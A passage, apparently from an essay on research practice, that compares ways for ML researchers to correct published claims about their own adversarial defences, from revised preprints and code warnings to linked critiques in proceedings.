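The options differ in who is likely to see a correction, who checks it and how long it will last.

| Option | Who is likely to see it | Who checks it | Will it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised preprint | People who open the latest version | Nobody, usually | Yes, with earlier versions |
| OpenReview comment | People who scroll down the paper's page | Other commenters, if any | As long as the page does |
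| Note in the code | People who install the defence | Users who rerun it | Until the authors edit or delete it |
| Retrospective | People who follow a link or visit the site | Organisers confirm authorship | Depends on the site |
| New conference paper | People who search for later work | Reviewers | Yes |
| Leaderboard entry | People who compare defences | Maintainers | Depends on the maintainers |
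| Linked critique, as proposed | People who open the original in the proceedings | Reviewers, and usually the criticised authors | Yes, if the conference keeps the link |

The quickest corrections get the least checking, but this matters less for self-reports than for attacks by outsiders. An outsider's unreviewed claim might be mistaken or unfair, so readers have reason to wait. When researchers report that their own defence keeps at most 10% of images safe, and supply the altered images, readers can reasonably stop relying on the earlier 60% figure straight away. Review is more important for the rest of the report, especially a proposed repair or a complaint about earlier critics.

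A team can also combine these forms of correction with little extra work. It could revise the preprint's abstract and add a warning to the code on the day it decides to go public, then link both to the new paper once reviewers have accepted it. The footnote that ML Retrospectives recommended takes a few minutes to add and would have helped readers of Neural Cleanse, whose authors described its limits in a paper with a different name. People who read only the printed proceedings would still miss the correction, and the authors can't fix that without the conference's help.
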